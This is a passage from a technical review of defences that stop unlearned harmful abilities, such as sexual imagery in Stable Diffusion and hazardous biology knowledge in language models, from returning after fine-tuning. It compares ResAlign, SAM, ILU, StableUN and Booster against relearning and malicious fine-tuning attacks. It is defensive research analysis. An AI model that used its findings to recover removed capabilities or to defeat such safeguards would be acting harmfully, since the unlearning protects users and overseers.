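ResAlign has the lowest rate in every column. After fine-tuning on DiffusionDB, the detector flagged about one in 15 of its images, compared with more than one in three for the original model before any unlearning. AdvUnlearn, the next safest model at release, returned most of the way to the original rate. The two LCFDSD models did poorly even though they were designed to withstand malicious fine-tuning. ResAlign also did little damage to ordinary images. Its FID, which measures how much generated images differ from real ones (lower is better), was 18.18, compared with 16.90 for the original model and 47.21 for LCFDSD-NG.

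The comparison with AdvUnlearn tests it more harshly than ordinary use would. AdvUnlearn unlearns by changing the text encoder, the part of the generator that processes the prompt. The standard fine-tuning script doesn't train the text encoder, but Li and colleagues trained it to test each method's worst case. A user who followed the script would not directly overwrite AdvUnlearn's changes.

ResAlign's lead also depends on whether we compare the final rates or how much the rates rose during fine-tuning. On DiffusionDB, ResAlign's rate rose by 0.067 and RECE's by 0.073, even though RECE doesn't simulate fine-tuning. Most of ResAlign's advantage over RECE on that dataset was therefore already there at release. ResAlign had a clearer advantage on DreamBench++, where its rate rose by 0.017 and RECE's by 0.031. The final rate matters more to someone deciding which model to release, but the rise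 is closer to what the hypergradient is supposed to control.

The very low starting rate is probably due largely to the choice of L_harm. Training a model to be bad at denoising sexual images makes it respond to such prompts with distorted, mosaic-like pictures, which contain little for a nudity detector to flag. It sometimes does the same for harmless prompts with similar wording. When Li and colleagues replaced this loss with ESD's, which steers the model towards a coherent safe image, the rate was 0.0610 at release and rose to 0.0820 on DreamBench++ and 0.1182 on DiffusionDB. Plain ESD started at a similar level and rose to 0.1661 and 0.2209. This is better evidence that the simulated fine-tuning helps, since both models use the same unlearning loss. The comparison is still imperfect, because the model with simulated fine-tuning went through LoRA fine-tuning and the plain ESD model went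 through full fine-tuning.

ResAlign's lead is also smaller on a second measure, the Unsafe Score, which uses a different classifier and 200 different prompts. After fine-tuning on DiffusionDB, ESD scored 0.0817, about 1.5 times ResAlign's 0.0550, whereas its Inappropriate Rate was 3.2 times ResAlign's.

### Beyond the default test

ResAlign's simulated runs last at most 30 steps, so even the default test of 200 steps requires it to generalise to longer runs. Li and colleagues extended the test to 500 steps and found that ResAlign's rate stayed low throughout, while the rates of the other methods climbed quickly and fluctuated. Changing the learning rate also made little difference. With LoRA on DiffusionDB, ResAlign's rate stayed between 0.043 and 0.069 at every learning rate they tried, including one ten times higher than any in the simulations.

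The optimiser mattered more. The rate after DiffusionDB was 0.0118 with plain gradient descent, 0.0478 with AdamW and 0.0687 with Adam. Plain gradient descent is an easy test if it used the default learning rate, because 200 such steps hardly move the weights. (The Adam figure comes from a LoRA experiment but is identical to the one in the main table, which is for full fine-tuning with AdamW. One of the labels may be wrong.)

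They also tried four popular ways of personalising an image generator: DreamBooth with photographs of a dog, LoRA with Pokémon pictures, CustomDiffusion with paintings and SVDiff with faces. The simulations didn't include the last two methods. ResAlign's rate was between 0.0011 and 0.0050 in all four cases, and the models learned the new subjects about as well as the original model did. But they compared ResAlign only with the original model, whose rate stayed above 0.32, so a weaker unlearning method might have passed these tests too. The same is true of experiments on four other generators, including the larger SDXL, where ResAlign's rates after LoRA fine-tuning ranged from 0.031 to 0.087.

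Unsafe data did much more damage. When Li and colleagues replaced part of the benign data with sexually explicit images, the rate of harmful output rose with the proportion for every method. Once at least a fifth of the data was unsafe, most methods other than ResAlign came close to the original model's rate. ResAlign stayed well below them at every proportion, but in a test of fine-tuning attacks designed against it, explicit data brought its rate to about 0.24, two-thirds of the original model's. Li and colleagues say these attacks did about as much damage as standard fine-tuning, so ordinary training on the same data presumably has a similar effect.

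They argue that perfect resistance may be impossible, because an attacker can always teach the model the harmful ability as if it were new. That is plausible, but the experiment has no control model that never had the ability, so it can't separate relearning from new learning. Some of the ability probably did survive unlearning, because an automated search for adversarial prompts, which leaves the weights unchanged, got sexual images from ResAlign in 33.9% of cases.

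### How much of the gain comes from the proximal formula?

ResAlign differs from the other methods in the main table in several ways, so Li and colleagues added its components one at a time and measured the rate after fine-tuning on DreamBench++. With none of the components, the rate was 0.2266. Adding the hypergradient, with fixed simulated data and settings, lowered it to 0.1826. Varying the simulated data lowered it to 0.0322, and varying the settings as well lowered it to 0.0186.

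Of the total fall, 21% came with the hypergradient, 72% with the varied data and 7% with the varied settings. Even the 21% may overstate the proximal formula's contribution. The starting version presumably had no simulated fine-tuning, so the first step added both the simulation and the proximal derivative. A derivative that takes less compute, applied to the same simulated run, might have achieved part of the 21%.

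However, the components may depend on one another. Varied data can help only if the hypergradient turns each simulated run into a useful update. To isolate the formula's effect, we would need to keep the varied data and change only the derivative.

The paper's appendix has a comparison of roughly this kind. In early trials, Li and colleagues tried the first-order approximation, which leaves out the curvature correction. The rate after DiffusionDB was 0.16, compared with 0.07 for the proximal version. This large difference is the best evidence for the formula, but it comes from a single pair of numbers with no error margins, and it isn't clear whether they tuned the first-order version as carefully as the proximal one.

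The 0.16 for the first-order version of ResAlign is odd, because two other defences that use the first-order approximation did better. On DiffusionDB, IMMA, which was originally designed to stop generators from learning chosen concepts, finished at 0.1321, and Meta-Unlearning finished at 0.1515. According to Li and colleagues, both simulate fine-tuning with fixed data and settings. If varied data alone helped as much as the ablation suggests, the first-order version of ResAlign should have beaten both, assuming it had varied data. Perhaps varied data work well only with the proximal derivative, or perhaps the first-order version was badly tuned. Testing each derivative with both fixed and varied data could distinguish these explanations, but the paper doesn't include that experiment.

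It's also unclear why varying the data helped so much. Li and colleagues say that a model trained against a fixed dataset overfits, learning to resist fine-tuning on that dataset and little else. But the pool contained unsafe prompts as well as benign ones, so some of the improvement could come from simulating harmful fine-tuning rather than from variety. The ablation doesn't separate the two.

The last step, from 0.0322 to 0.0186, is small enough to be noise. The fine-tuning was repeated with three seeds, but the paper doesn't mention repeating the unlearning, which is also random. Results at nearby settings of β, the weight on the rise in harm, suggest how much the results can vary. With β at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, the rate was 0.038, 0.046 and 0.018 after DreamBench++, and 0.096, 0.069 and 0.083 after DiffusionDB.

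A separate experiment gives better evidence for varying the settings. A model trained only against simulated full fine-tuning had a rate of 0.028 after real full fine-tuning and 0.084 after LoRA. A model trained only against simulated LoRA had rates of 0.096 and 0.045, and one trained against a mixture of the two had rates of 0.030 and 0.051. Li and colleagues write that the mixture also improved performance on the methods seen in training, but in both cases the model trained only against the matching method did slightly better. The mixture's benefit was protection against the other method, which is useful to a defender who doesn't know how users will fine-tune the model.

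Averaging more simulated runs per update also helped. The rate after DiffusionDB fell from 0.092 with one run to 0.068 with three and 0.054 with five. So the quality of the simulation mattered in several experiments, but the evidence for the proximal derivative itself comes mainly from the comparison between 0.16 and 0.07.

### What γ and β reveal about accuracy

Li and colleagues trained versions of ResAlign with different values of γ and fine-tuned each on both datasets. They found similar patterns on both and describe the method as stable for γ between 0 and 1. They attribute this to a trade-off in which a larger γ approximates the real fine-tuned model better but makes the estimated hypergradient more variable.

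The first half of that explanation doesn't match the algorithm, because γ appears only in the derivative and can't bring the simulated endpoint closer to the real one. The instability at large γ could also come from the linear solver failing to converge.

As γ approaches zero, the proximal hypergradient approaches the first-order one. If ResAlign performed equally well all the way to zero, the curvature correction would have no effect. But in the appendix, the first-order version had more than twice ResAlign's rate. Either performance worsens somewhere close to zero, or the first-order trial differed from ResAlign in some other way.

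The results for β raise more doubt about the hypergradient's accuracy. At β = 1, the objective leaves out harm at release. This should work well if the hypergradient is accurate, because the tests measure harm after fine-tuning. But the harm rates were 0.160 on DreamBench++ and 0.241 on DiffusionDB, compared with 0.017 and 0.061 at β = 0.9.

Such a large change is surprising because, in the simulated runs that use plain gradient descent, the exact hypergradient should be almost the same as the ordinary gradient of L_harm at θ, as long as the curvature is moderate. Shifting the last tenth of the weight from one to the other should then make little difference. According to the paper, a β close to 1 gives too little weight to the model's current harmfulness and destabilises training. But in the plain gradient descent runs, an accurate hypergradient would contain nearly the same information about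 current harm, so the result suggests that the computed hypergradient needs the ordinary gradient to correct it. Runs with Adam or LoRA may behave differently, and noise from small batches of data could contribute.

Li and colleagues never compare a proximal endpoint with a real one, or a proximal hypergradient with an exact one, though doing so would settle much of this. They report that on a single A100, a data-centre GPU, they could differentiate exactly through only three steps of fine-tuning. Three steps would have been enough to check whether the proximal formula points in roughly the right direction, though not whether it stays accurate over 200.

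They do offer a theoretical explanation, and it doesn't depend on the proximal formula. Suppose fine-tuning displaces the weights by a small random vector δ of typical length σ, with an average of zero and no preferred direction. In a second-order expansion of L_harm, the gradient term averages out and leaves

E[L_harm(θ + δ) − L_harm(θ)] ≈ (σ²/2d) tr(∇²L_harm(θ)),

where d is the number of weights and tr, the trace, adds up the curvatures in all directions. Penalising the rise in harm should then favour weights around which L_harm is less sharply curved. This would also explain why varied simulations help, since they displace the weights in more directions.

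The zero-average assumption is strong because fine-tuning follows the gradient of L_FT. It removes from the derivation the first-order effect by which even benign training can raise harm. A low trace also doesn't guarantee a flat surface, because large positive and negative curvatures can cancel. The authors acknowledge this and expect their varied simulations to prevent such cancellation along the directions that fine-tuning takes, but they don't report measuring the curvature.

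### Independent tests

No independent test of ResAlign seems to have appeared by December 2026, although a brief search could easily miss one. Li and colleagues have released their code and trained models, so other researchers could test ResAlign without repeating the unlearning.

A later paper, *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Aladawi, Alam and Karray, 2026), studies the same problem but doesn't include ResAlign. It also uses Stable Diffusion v1.4, and tests whether a style (Van Gogh's) and an object (golf balls) return during fine-tuning on other subjects. Its defence trains an already unlearned model a little further, restricting the updates to directions that leave a set of visually similar concepts unaffected, and doesn't simulate fine-tuning. On a model unlearned with one version of ESD, this reduced the peak rate at which a classifier recognised Van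 Gogh's style from 71.4% to 28.6%, just under the paper's 30% threshold for a revival. On a model unlearned with another version of ESD, it didn't delay the return of golf balls.

Their results also show why it would be useful to test ResAlign on concepts other than sexual content, the only kind its published tests cover. Receler kept both Van Gogh's style and golf balls below the revival threshold without any added defence, but in the experiments by Li and colleagues its rate of sexual images nearly tripled after fine-tuning on DiffusionDB. Part of the difference may come from the procedure, because Li and colleagues also fine-tuned the small added modules in which Receler does its unlearning. But the concept probably matters too. Aladawi and colleagues found that, in the same version of ESD, golf balls returned after much less fine-tuning than Van Gogh's style.

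*Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a broader survey, also leaves out ResAlign. It examines twelve unlearning methods on Stable Diffusion v1.5, including AdvUnlearn and Meta-Unlearning. Its aim was to identify the erased concepts from changes in the weights, so its results wouldn't have measured resistance to fine-tuning even if ResAlign had been included.

It is unclear whether anyone has tried the proximal formula against relearning in language models. The closest language-model defence that Li and colleagues discuss is Booster, which simulates a single step of harmful fine-tuning and uses the first-order approximation. Their argument for the proximal formula relies on image generators learning new subjects through small updates, so ResAlign's results are weak evidence about how the formula would perform on a language model.

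## Can the loss around the current weights stand in for later fine-tuning?

ResAlign has to simulate a short fine-tuning run before it can apply the proximal formula, and its results depended heavily on which runs it simulated. Neighbourhood methods skip the simulation and use how L_harm changes near θ. If no small change to the weights makes the model much more harmful, fine-tuning that changes them only slightly can't either.

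A defender can look at the most harmful point near the current weights or at the average over nearby points. These can differ greatly in a space with billions of dimensions.

### The worst case in a ball

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, treat unlearning as a contest. The defender chooses θ, and an attacker then adds any displacement of length at most ρ. The defender therefore minimises

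max L_harm(θ + δ) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ,

plus a retain loss, evaluated at θ itself, that protects the model's ordinary abilities. The attacker in this contest maximises L_harm directly, so the formula describes malicious fine-tuning more closely than benign fine-tuning.

Finding the exact maximum is impractical for a large model, but a linear approximation makes it easy:

L_harm(θ + δ) ≈ L_harm(θ) + δ · ∇L_harm(θ).

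The dot product is largest when δ points along the gradient and uses the full length allowed, so

δ* = ρ ∇L_harm(θ) / ‖∇L_harm(θ)‖,

and the predicted rise in harm is ρ‖∇L_harm(θ)‖. With two weights, a gradient of (3, 4) and ρ = 0.01, for example, δ* is (0.006, 0.008) and the predicted rise is 0.05.

This is sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which was originally developed to help models generalise to new data. At each update, the algorithm computes the gradient of L_harm at θ, moves to θ + δ*, and computes the gradient again. It then returns to θ and updates it using the second gradient and the gradient of the retain loss. The algorithm leaves out the dependence of δ* on θ, which changes the gradient only at order ρ².

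The second gradient contains information about curvature, even though the algorithm never computes a second derivative. To first order in ρ, it equals ∇L_harm(θ) + ρH_harm v, where H_harm is the Hessian of L_harm and v is the unit vector along the gradient. At a stationary point the terms of the gradient only have to cancel one another, so training need not drive the curvature term H_harm v towards zero, contrary to what Fan and colleagues infer. To first order, SAM penalises the length of the gradient, so it favours places where L_harm is not steep. Curvature adds to the worst-case loss only at second order in ρ.

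### How well SAM resists relearning

Fan and colleagues tested SAM mainly on WMDP's biology questions, using a seven-billion-parameter model called Zephyr. They added it to negative preference optimisation (NPO), a more stable relative of gradient ascent that treats the forget set as examples of bad answers. They also tried four other ways of smoothing the loss:

- Random smoothing averages L_harm over random displacements.
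- A gradient penalty adds the gradient's length to the loss explicitly.
- Curvature regularisation penalises the change in the gradient over a small step along v.
- Weight averaging combines checkpoints from late in the unlearning run.

They then fine-tuned each model on a few examples from the forget set. The table shows the percentage of biology questions each model answered correctly, so lower is safer. The original model scores about 64%, and guessing gives 25%. The last column shows accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, before the attack.

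| Method | After unlearning | 20 examples, one pass | 60 examples, one pass | 20 examples, three passes | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 26 | 43 | 63 | 63 | 44 |
| NPO + SAM | 26 | 30 | 55 | 41 | 42 |
| NPO + random smoothing | 26 | 35 | 59 | 58 | 41 |
| NPO + curvature regularisation | 25 | 38 | 57 | 48 | 43 |
| NPO + gradient penalty | 27 | 39 | 57 | 57 | 45 |
| NPO + weight averaging | 26 | 31 | 60 | 57 | 46 |

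SAM did best against each of these attacks, though it lowered the MMLU score by two points. But SAM mostly slowed relearning. After one pass through 60 examples, the SAM model had regained about three-quarters of the accuracy that unlearning had removed.

The gradient penalty and SAM are the same to first order, yet after three passes one model scored 57% and the other 41%. The comparison is uneven because the search over penalty strengths ran from 1 to 10, while SAM used ρ = 0.01. The result still suggests that the ranking of the methods depends on their settings as well as their formulas.

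SAM helped much less with RMU, the method that scrambles one layer's representation. After one pass through 60 examples, accuracy was 64% without SAM and 60% with it. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the attacker being able to change all 32 of the model's layers, while RMU changed only layers 5 to 7 and SAM displaced only layers 1 to 7. A neighbourhood that leaves out the other layers offers little protection against changes to them. Displacing layers 1 to 7 worked better than displacing only layers 5 to 7, which supports this explanation.

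The gains were also modest on MUSE, a benchmark for removing copyrighted text. It scores how closely a model's continuation of a passage matches the original. For the Harry Potter books, the score was 99.6 before unlearning and zero after it. Relearning raised it to 67.5 with NPO and 58.4 with SAM. For BBC news articles, the score was 58.3 before unlearning, and relearning raised it to 56.6 with NPO and 51.5 with SAM.

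The radius ρ needed tuning. On the Harry Potter task, ρ = 0.001 gave no protection against verbatim recall. Raising ρ from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the relearned score further, to 53.0, but the model's score on material it was supposed to retain fell from 35.5 to 23.9.

Other researchers have since extended the idea. *Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (2026) uses SAM to remove hallucinations from models that handle both images and text. *SAUL* (2026) applies separate worst-case displacements to the forget loss and the retain loss, so that the model's ordinary abilities, as well as the forgetting, survive small changes to the weights.

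### The average case

For benign fine-tuning, an average may be more realistic than the worst case. It is also the basis of the trace formula with which Li and colleagues explain ResAlign's success. To derive the formula for a model with d weights, write the displacement as δ = σz, where z is a random vector with mean zero and E[zzᵀ] = I/d, so that z has no preferred direction. The root-mean-square length of δ is then σ. Expanding L_harm to second order gives

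L_harm(θ + δ) − L_harm(θ) ≈ σ ∇L_harm(θ) · z + (σ²/2) zᵀH_harm z.

The first term averages to zero because z does. For the other term, rewrite zᵀH_harm z as the trace of zzᵀH_harm, and replace zzᵀ by its average, I/d. The expected rise is therefore

(σ²/2d) tr(H_harm).

Random smoothing explicitly minimises this kind of average. If each weight gets independent noise with variance s², then σ² = s²d, and smoothing adds roughly (s²/2) tr(H_harm) to the loss.

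The average rise can be small even when one direction is dangerous. Suppose d = 100, σ = 1, the gradient is zero, and H_harm has a single nonzero eigenvalue of 10. The average rise is 10/200 = 0.05. If fine-tuning moves the weights the same distance along the corresponding eigenvector, the rise is 10/2 = 5, a hundred times as much. In a model with billions of weights, the ratio could be far larger.

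The average also ignores slopes. On a steep straight ramp, the average rise would be zero because uphill and downhill displacements cancel, but a single gradient step up the ramp would still make the model more harmful. SAM would detect the slope because it penalises the length of the gradient.

### Does fine-tuning have a preferred direction?

The trace formula is a special case. If the displacement has mean m and second-moment matrix C = E[δδᵀ], the expected rise becomes

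∇L_harm(θ) · m + ½ tr(C H_harm).

The formula used by Li and colleagues requires m = 0 and C = (σ²/d)I. They justify assuming no preferred direction by the variety of ResAlign's simulated runs, but acknowledge that the assumption could fail when the displacement is large or irregularly distributed. Varied runs also don't necessarily spread over all directions. ResAlign makes 120 updates, so even with five simulated runs per update it produces only 600 displacements, in a model with hundreds of millions of weights.

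There is also direct evidence that weight displacements have a preferred direction. In *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared how the Zephyr model's weights moved during unlearning with NPO and during later fine-tuning. The cosine between the two displacements was −0.41, so fine-tuning partly reversed the earlier movement. Two random directions in a seven-billion-dimensional space would typically have a cosine of about 0.00001 in absolute value.

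*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) finds a similar pattern in the model's representations. Existing unlearning methods mostly change the dominant components, which are the directions in which the representations vary most. Relearning reverses these changes much more easily than changes to minor components. This result concerns representations, not weights, but it suggests that fine-tuning does not behave like random noise.

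The trace formula also treats σ as constant across values of θ, but how far fine-tuning moves the weights depends on where it starts. A defender could reduce relearning by finding weights that users' training needs to change less, and the trace would not reflect the improvement.

None of this invalidates ResAlign's training method, which never computes the trace. The assumption affects only the explanation for its success.

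The same problem weakens loss-surface plots, a popular kind of evidence for smoothing. Fan and colleagues plot the loss around their models along two random directions, and the surfaces look much flatter after SAM than after plain NPO. But a random direction is almost perpendicular to the direction fine-tuning takes, so the plots are weak evidence about the loss along that path. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) gives another reason for caution. It compares SAM-trained image classifiers with "grokked" ones, which are trained long after they have fitted their data, until they suddenly generalise. The grokked models were better at unlearning, and the paper concludes that flatness alone can't explain their advantage.

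*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (Dang, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) adds random noise to a model's activations while it processes harmless queries. The noise is meant to keep the model working normally when a query happens to contain a word from the forget set. The paper doesn't claim to prevent relearning.

### Penalising the pull of fine-tuning

A defender who cares about benign fine-tuning could use the user's loss as well as the harm loss. If ∇L_FT(θ) were zero, gradient descent on the user's data would never leave θ, so the unlearned knowledge could not return. Wang and colleagues use a version of this idea in invariant LLM unlearning (ILU). ILU is based on invariant risk minimisation, which trains a single model to be optimal in several training environments at once. ILU treats each fine-tuning dataset as an environment.

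It doesn't penalise the full gradient, however. It multiplies the model's output by an imaginary scalar w and minimises

L_harm(θ) + λ [dL_FT(w · output)/dw at w = 1]²,

along with a retain loss. The bracket is a single number, whereas the full gradient has one entry for each weight.

A short calculation shows what that number measures. Suppose w multiplies the raw scores u_k that the model gives to each possible next word k. Let p_k be the resulting probabilities and y the correct word. For the usual prediction loss, the derivative at w = 1 is

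Σ p_k u_k − u_y,

averaged over the fine-tuning data. It is zero when making the model uniformly more or less confident would not improve its predictions. A model can meet this condition and still have a large gradient with respect to its weights.

ILU models still learn from fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on six ordinary tasks, including school mathematics, news classification and paraphrase detection, RMU models with and without ILU reached almost the same average accuracy on those tasks (82.3% and 82.4%). So ILU can't work by preventing fine-tuning from changing the weights.

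It still worked well. The table gives accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, so lower is again safer. For benign fine-tuning, Wang and colleagues trained each model until its performance on the new task stopped improving, and averaged the results over three checkpoints and all six tasks. The relearning attack was one pass through 60 examples from the forget set.

| Method | Before fine-tuning | After benign fine-tuning | After relearning attack |
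|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 32 | 58 | 64 |
| RMU + SAM | 34 | – | 40 |
| RMU + ILU | 32 | 35 | 46 |
| NPO | 48 | 53 | 63 |
| NPO + SAM | 44 | – | 46 |
| NPO + ILU | 44 | 44 | 50 |

All the ILU models in the table used only GSM8K, a dataset of mathematics problems, for the penalty, and the protection carried over to the other five tasks. Using three datasets was no better. With RMU, accuracy after benign fine-tuning was 36% with three datasets and 35% with one. In ResAlign, by contrast, varied data brought most of the improvement. Using the forget set for the penalty worked less well, probably because the penalty then encourages good predictions on the material the model is supposed to forget.

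ILU was also robust on another model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Its average accuracy after benign fine-tuning was 30%, compared with 39% for plain NPO. TAR, a defence that simulates fine-tuning attacks during training, also scored 30%. On MUSE's news articles, fine-tuning on a commonsense reasoning task raised plain NPO's verbatim score from 2.5 to 57.3, nearly the original 58.4, while ILU's stayed at zero.

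Wang and colleagues explain these results by comparing the directions in which unlearning and later fine-tuning moved the weights. The cosine between the two displacements was −0.41 for NPO but 0.09 for ILU, so fine-tuning after ILU no longer moved the weights back towards the original model. This comparison doesn't explain why a penalty on one number should have had that effect.

SAM resisted the relearning attack better than ILU. This makes sense because SAM's displacement follows the gradient of L_harm, roughly as an attacker does, whereas ILU uses only harmless data. The paper doesn't give SAM's results on the six benign tasks, so it doesn't show which method is better for ordinary users.

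The SAM figures are also much better than those Fan and colleagues reported for the same kind of attack on the same model. For RMU with SAM, accuracy after relearning was 40%, compared with 60% in Fan and colleagues' paper, even though both started from 34% and the two papers agreed on plain RMU. For NPO with SAM, it was 46% compared with 55%, although those models started from different accuracies. The two teams share several members, so unfamiliarity with the method probably doesn't explain the gap. SAM's benefit seems to depend strongly on details of the set-up.

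### Combining several perturbations

StableUN, which Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Beyond Sharp Minima*, probes the neighbourhood in several ways. At each update, it first takes one ordinary unlearning step to reach temporary weights. It then picks two of four perturbations at random and measures the forget loss after each:

- SAM's step of fixed length along the gradient
- a step proportional to the gradient
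- Gaussian noise
- an average of the last five checkpoints

Wu and colleagues call the result "forgetting feedback". A separate "remembering feedback" measures the temporary model's loss on data it should retain.

The gradients from the two kinds of feedback often conflict. Call them a for forgetting and b for remembering. If a · b is negative, StableUN replaces a with

a − (a · b / ‖b‖²) b,

which removes the part of a that would undo b. It then adds the two and updates the original weights.

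Wu and colleagues added StableUN to five unlearning methods, then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 20, 40 or 80 examples from the forget set. Compared with the plain methods, StableUN lowered accuracy after relearning by an average of about 15 percentage points on WMDP's biology questions and 10 on its cybersecurity questions. With NPO on the Harry Potter task, the verbatim score after relearning fell from 43.8 to 15.2. On the news articles, it fell from 46.7 to 21.5, but the score on a test of factual knowledge about the same articles hardly changed (50.2 and 50.8).

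Removing parts of StableUN shows that its forgetting feedback limits relearning but needs remembering feedback to preserve general ability. With gradient ascent, relearning on 40 examples raised accuracy on the hazardous questions by 9.9 points. Forgetting feedback alone reduced this rise to 0.2 points, but it also lowered MMLU accuracy from 37% to 26%, close to guessing. Adding remembering feedback restored MMLU accuracy to 37%, and relearning then raised accuracy on the hazardous questions by only 0.1 points.

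It is less clear that the neighbourhood is responsible. The default radius is 10⁻⁷, which for the SAM-style perturbation is the length of the whole displacement. To first order, this raises the loss by 10⁻⁷ times the length of the gradient, which is negligible unless the gradient is enormous. For Gaussian noise, the radius is the standard deviation of the noise added to each weight, so the displacement is longer by a factor of √d. Forgetting feedback also adds the forget loss a second time at every update, which could strengthen unlearning even if the perturbations did nothing.

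Accuracy rose 8.2 points after relearning at a radius of 10⁻⁸, but only 0.1 at 10⁻⁷. Oddly, accuracy before relearning was exactly 24.36% at every radius from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁴, which would make sense if the model gave the same answer to every question. The paper also labels these results as biology, while identical baseline and default figures appear elsewhere under cybersecurity. Running StableUN with the radius set to zero would show how much the perturbations contribute. A comparison with SAM would also help, since Wu and colleagues compare StableUN only with the plain methods.

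### When does a neighbourhood bound real fine-tuning?

An advantage of using the worst case over a ball is that if the fine-tuned endpoint θ_FT lies inside the ball, L_harm(θ_FT) can't exceed the maximum over the ball, whatever data, optimiser or number of steps produced it. The proximal approximation, which uses the Moreau envelope, doesn't guarantee this. It takes the proximal point as its prediction of the endpoint, and if that prediction is wrong, harm at the true endpoint could be much higher.

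The two are mathematically close, though. Suppose we replace the hard limit on distance with a penalty, and let the attacker maximise

L_harm(θ + δ) − ‖δ‖²/(2γ).

The maximum in the worst-case problem with a distance penalty is minus the Moreau envelope of −L_harm. If the user's loss L_FT is −L_harm, as Fan and colleagues assume for their attacker, the proximal point also solves this problem. A benign user has a different loss, so the proximal point may be far from the most harmful point in the ball.

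SAM doesn't provide the guarantee either, because it doesn't find the true maximum. It evaluates L_harm at one point in the ball, which gives a lower bound on the worst case. An upper bound requires a limit on curvature. If no eigenvalue of H_harm exceeds S anywhere in the ball, then harm inside it is at most

L_harm(θ) + ρ‖∇L_harm(θ)‖ + Sρ²/2.

Nobody knows a useful value of S for a large language model.

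A bigger problem is that the balls are tiny. Fan and colleagues used a radius of ρ = 0.01 for models with about seven billion weights, an average of roughly 10⁻⁷ per weight. Adam's first step moves each weight by about the learning rate η, so it moves the whole vector of d weights by about η√d. At η = 10⁻⁶, the lowest rate that Wang and colleagues considered for fine-tuning, the step is about 0.08, or eight times the radius. At 10⁻⁵ it is more than eighty times the radius. Full fine-tuning with Adam would therefore leave the ball on its first step, and the bound would no longer apply.

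SAM's success against relearning must therefore come from effects beyond the ball. Reducing the slope of L_harm at every unlearning update could flatten the loss over a much wider region, but the theory doesn't establish that it does. *SAUL* warns that robustness to weight perturbations doesn't by itself imply resistance to recovery attacks.

The defender also can't just use a much larger ball. Once ρ is at least the distance between θ and the original model, the ball contains the original model, so the worst case is at least as harmful as it would be without unlearning. Real fine-tuning might move the weights that far without reaching the original model, because it moves them in particular directions. A more useful neighbourhood would extend far in those directions and only a short way in others, but the defender has to run at least some fine-tuning to find them.

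## How far can a short or reused simulated run replace a long one?

A defender who uses a simulation method fine-tunes a copy of the model, measures L_harm at the resulting weights, and updates θ to lower that value. Strictly, every update needs a new simulated run. Some methods reduce the computation by keeping each run very short. Others do a long run occasionally and reuse its displacement δ for many updates.

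### The first-order shortcut

Most of these methods also use the first-order approximation to avoid differentiating through the run. They compute g, the gradient of L_harm at the simulated endpoint, and apply it directly to θ, as if the derivative of θ_FT with respect to θ were the identity matrix. This lets the defender discard the intermediate weights and avoid computing Hessian-vector products.

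The shortcut dates back to *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (MAML, 2017), which found that, on a collection of small photographs, it performed nearly as well as full differentiation and made the computation about 33% faster. The paper's partial explanation is that common neural networks are almost linear over short distances, so their second derivatives are often close to zero. But in later character-recognition experiments by Rajeswaran and colleagues, the shortcut lost six percentage points. *On the Convergence Theory of Gradient-Based Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning Algorithms* (2019) works out when omitting the second-derivative term is harmless, and *A New First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithm with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) describes the resulting bias as irreducible.

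For plain gradient descent, the identity-matrix shortcut leaves out the factor (1 − ηh)^T along each direction of curvature h, where η is the learning rate and T is the number of steps. This factor stays close to 1 in a short run at a small learning rate, but such a run may end far from where real fine-tuning would. Longer runs get closer to the real endpoint but make the identity matrix a worse approximation.

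The shortcut has a better justification if the attacker lowers exactly the loss that the defender wants to keep high, so that L_FT = −L_harm. In that case, the gradient of the Moreau envelope at θ is the gradient of L_FT at the proximal point, with no derivative matrix. *Convergence of First-Order Algorithms for Meta-Learning with Moreau Envelopes* (2023) shows that the first-order gradient matches it with a relative error of at most (ηC)² after one step of size η on a loss with curvature at most C. A defender who follows the first-order gradient therefore approximately raises the envelope, which includes both the attacker's final loss and how far the attacker has to move the parameters. This justification doesn't apply to benign fine-tuning, where L_FT and L_harm are different losses.

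### From one step to sixty-four

The shortest simulated run is a single step, which *Booster* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses to help language models keep refusing harmful requests after someone fine-tunes them on partly harmful data. If L_harm is minus the prediction loss on harmful answers, the simulated displacement δ is a step of length ρ along the gradient of L_harm, as in SAM. SAM minimises L_harm(θ + δ), whereas Booster adds the rise L_harm(θ + δ) − L_harm(θ) as a penalty to an ordinary safety-training loss. With the shortcut, the gradient of the penalty is ∇L_harm(θ + δ) − ∇L_harm(θ), so each update needs two gradients on harmful data and one on safe data.

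The shortcut causes very little error in Booster, because δ has a fixed length and the missing term is only of order ρ². With an ordinary gradient step, whose length varies with the gradient, the shortcut would give only about half of the gradient of the rise. The direction would still be right for a small step, so a larger penalty coefficient could compensate.

Huang and colleagues report that Booster lowered average harmfulness scores by up to 17.26% compared with Vaccine, an earlier defence. But one simulated step only measures how quickly harm starts to rise, which may not predict the harm after an attacker continues for thousands of steps.

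*Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2024) also simulates very short runs, but it describes backpropagating through the simulated update instead of using the identity shortcut. Its result in the ResAlign comparison is therefore not good evidence about first-order gradients. The objective makes the model bad at denoising the forgotten images after fine-tuning, and makes harmless abilities related to the forgotten concept deteriorate if someone retrains the model on that concept. For a small step, the forgetting term penalises the squared length of the gradient, so it resembles the neighbourhood methods.

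Gao and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion v1.4, measuring the percentage of images that a detector flagged as nude. They started from a version of ESD that changes all the weights of the denoising network. After 50 steps of malicious fine-tuning, the rate was 2% with meta-unlearning and 32% without it. After 100 steps, the rates were 26% and 56%. The meta-unlearned model relearned quickly between steps 50 and 100, but the gap between it and plain ESD stayed at about 30 percentage points. After 300 steps of fine-tuning on images of harmless subjects such as dogs and houses, the rate was 6% with meta-unlearning and 15% without it.

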